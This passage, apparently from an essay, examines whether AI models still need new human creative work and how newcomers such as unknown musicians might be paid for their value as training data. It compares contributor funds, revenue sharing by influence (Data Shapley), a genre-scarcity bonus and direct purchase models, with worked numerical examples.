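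The strongest reason to think that AI progress doesn't depend on new human work is that models can improve through practice tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, so the OpenAI record omits its contribution. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

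Practice tasks work best where a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests, and a computer cannot check whether a ballad is moving. A developer could reward songs that people play, save or rate highly, but listeners mostly hear what is already popular or what a service recommends. Practice can therefore make models much better at mathematics without work from new human creators, while models that write songs still need people to show them what has changed in music.

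### Why newcomers are not paid for their value as data

A newcomer's song may be valuable to AI developers even if few people play it, because it is recent and made by a human. In principle, developers could pay for such songs, which would replace some of the income newcomers lose to machine-made music. Several things prevent this, apart from the legal question of whether developers need permission to use the songs.

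A single song barely changes a model, so its price would be tiny. Fresh work is valuable for training when there is a lot of it from many different people, and no single singer can withhold enough to bargain. If a singer invents a style and ten others copy it, a model can learn the style from any of the eleven, so leaving out the original singer would make little difference. A film studio that discovers an actor has the same problem, since others can benefit from the discovery without having paid for it.

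*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reviews the main ways of paying creators and proposes another. Ai and colleagues model a platform that buys work directly from creators.

| Scheme | What decides the payment | What an unknown creator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Licence with one large publisher | a negotiation over a whole archive | nothing, unless the publisher already has their work |
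| Contributor fund | the number of works supplied | a little, less as mass producers join |
| Share of revenue from AI output | each work's influence on the output | a fair share, if anyone could calculate it |
| Licence set by law | a rate that applies to everyone | depends on how the money is divided |
| Chaimanowong's bonus | the kind of work and how much of it there is | more in neglected genres |
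| Ai and colleagues' direct purchase | the creator's cost of production | at least their costs, if the platform buys from them |

The stock-image company Shutterstock runs a contributor fund that pays artists a share of its licensing revenue in proportion to how much they supplied. A hypothetical fund of $100,000 for a million images would pay 10 cents an image. A newcomer with 20 photographs would get $2, and someone with 10,000 generated pictures would get $1,000 unless the company could detect and exclude those pictures. Paying by volume therefore rewards people for adding to the flood of generated images that the fund is supposed to compensate artists for.

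Payment by influence avoids this, because a thousand near-identical pictures would add little to a model. The standard method, Data Shapley, adds a creator's work to many possible combinations of the other training data and averages how much the model improves. That often means retraining the model on each combination. Chaimanowong considers it practical only for dividing revenue among a few large suppliers, and notes that researchers dispute whether approximations that need less computation work on large models.

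Chaimanowong's own scheme needs neither an AI detector nor a measure of influence. In the model, creators and audiences each have a favourite kind of work. A creator can make that kind by hand at a cost, or generate a work for nothing but have no control over which kind comes out. If *p* is the share of the audience that likes a kind of work, *q* is the supply of it, and the platform keeps a share *γ* of revenue, each work earns

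$$(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Works in short supply earn more.

Suppose a music market without the bonus has two genres. Of both listeners and musicians, 80 percent prefer pop and 20 percent prefer jazz. The platform keeps half of the revenue, *α* is 0.5 and a handmade song costs 0.3 to make. Before AI, supply matches taste and each musician earns 0.5, or 0.2 after costs. Then a free generator becomes available, and its output is 90 percent pop and 10 percent jazz. If everyone uses it, a random generated song earns about 0.49. A jazz musician who went back to working by hand would earn 0.71, but only 0.41 after costs, which is less than 0.49, so nobody does. The supply of jazz halves, and there is no new human work to train the next generator on.

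A bonus for jazz helps people more than the generator, because a musician can choose to make jazz every time, while the generator produces it one time in ten. In this example, a bonus of 0.1 per jazz song would be just enough to bring some musicians back. But it would cost the platform about twice as much as the revenue it has lost, which is only 1 percent. Chaimanowong finds that such a scheme can raise the platform's profit, so whether it pays for itself depends on the numbers.

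Newcomers in crowded genres would get nothing from the bonus, however good they were. The model also gives every song within a genre an equal chance of being liked, and it gives creators no history. It leaves out discovery, so it can't show whether the bonus would reach an unknown jazz musician.

Ai and colleagues are more optimistic about human work in general. In their model, a platform needs a set amount of work in each field, and *x* units of human work let AI generate *μx^γ* more. Here *γ* measures how well the AI turns human work into additional output, and is at most 1. With invented values of 8 for *μ* and 0.5 for *γ*, a demand for 100 units takes about 46 human units and 54 machine-made ones. The first human unit lets the AI make 8 more, but the forty-sixth adds only about 0.6. Because the first few units are so productive, the platform always buys some, and no field disappears.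 In fields whose work also helps AI elsewhere, as images help a video generator, the platform buys more than its audience wants.

That is little comfort for newcomers, because the model treats all the creators in a field as a single creator. Jazz could survive in the model with only one famous band. The payments don't reflect the work's value as data either. The platform pays creators enough to make them report their costs honestly and keeps the rest of the work's value to it.

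Ai and colleagues also compare buying directly with buying through a broker, such as a data-labelling company or a large publisher. In their model the broker leaves both the platform and society worse off, because creators can learn from large public contracts what the buyer is willing to pay. But the model leaves out the cost of finding and paying each creator. An AI developer that owed $2 each to a million unknown musicians might spend more on the transfers than on the music, so in practice newcomers would probably need an intermediary. The distributors that already put their songs on streaming services and pass on the royalties could act as one at little extra cost.
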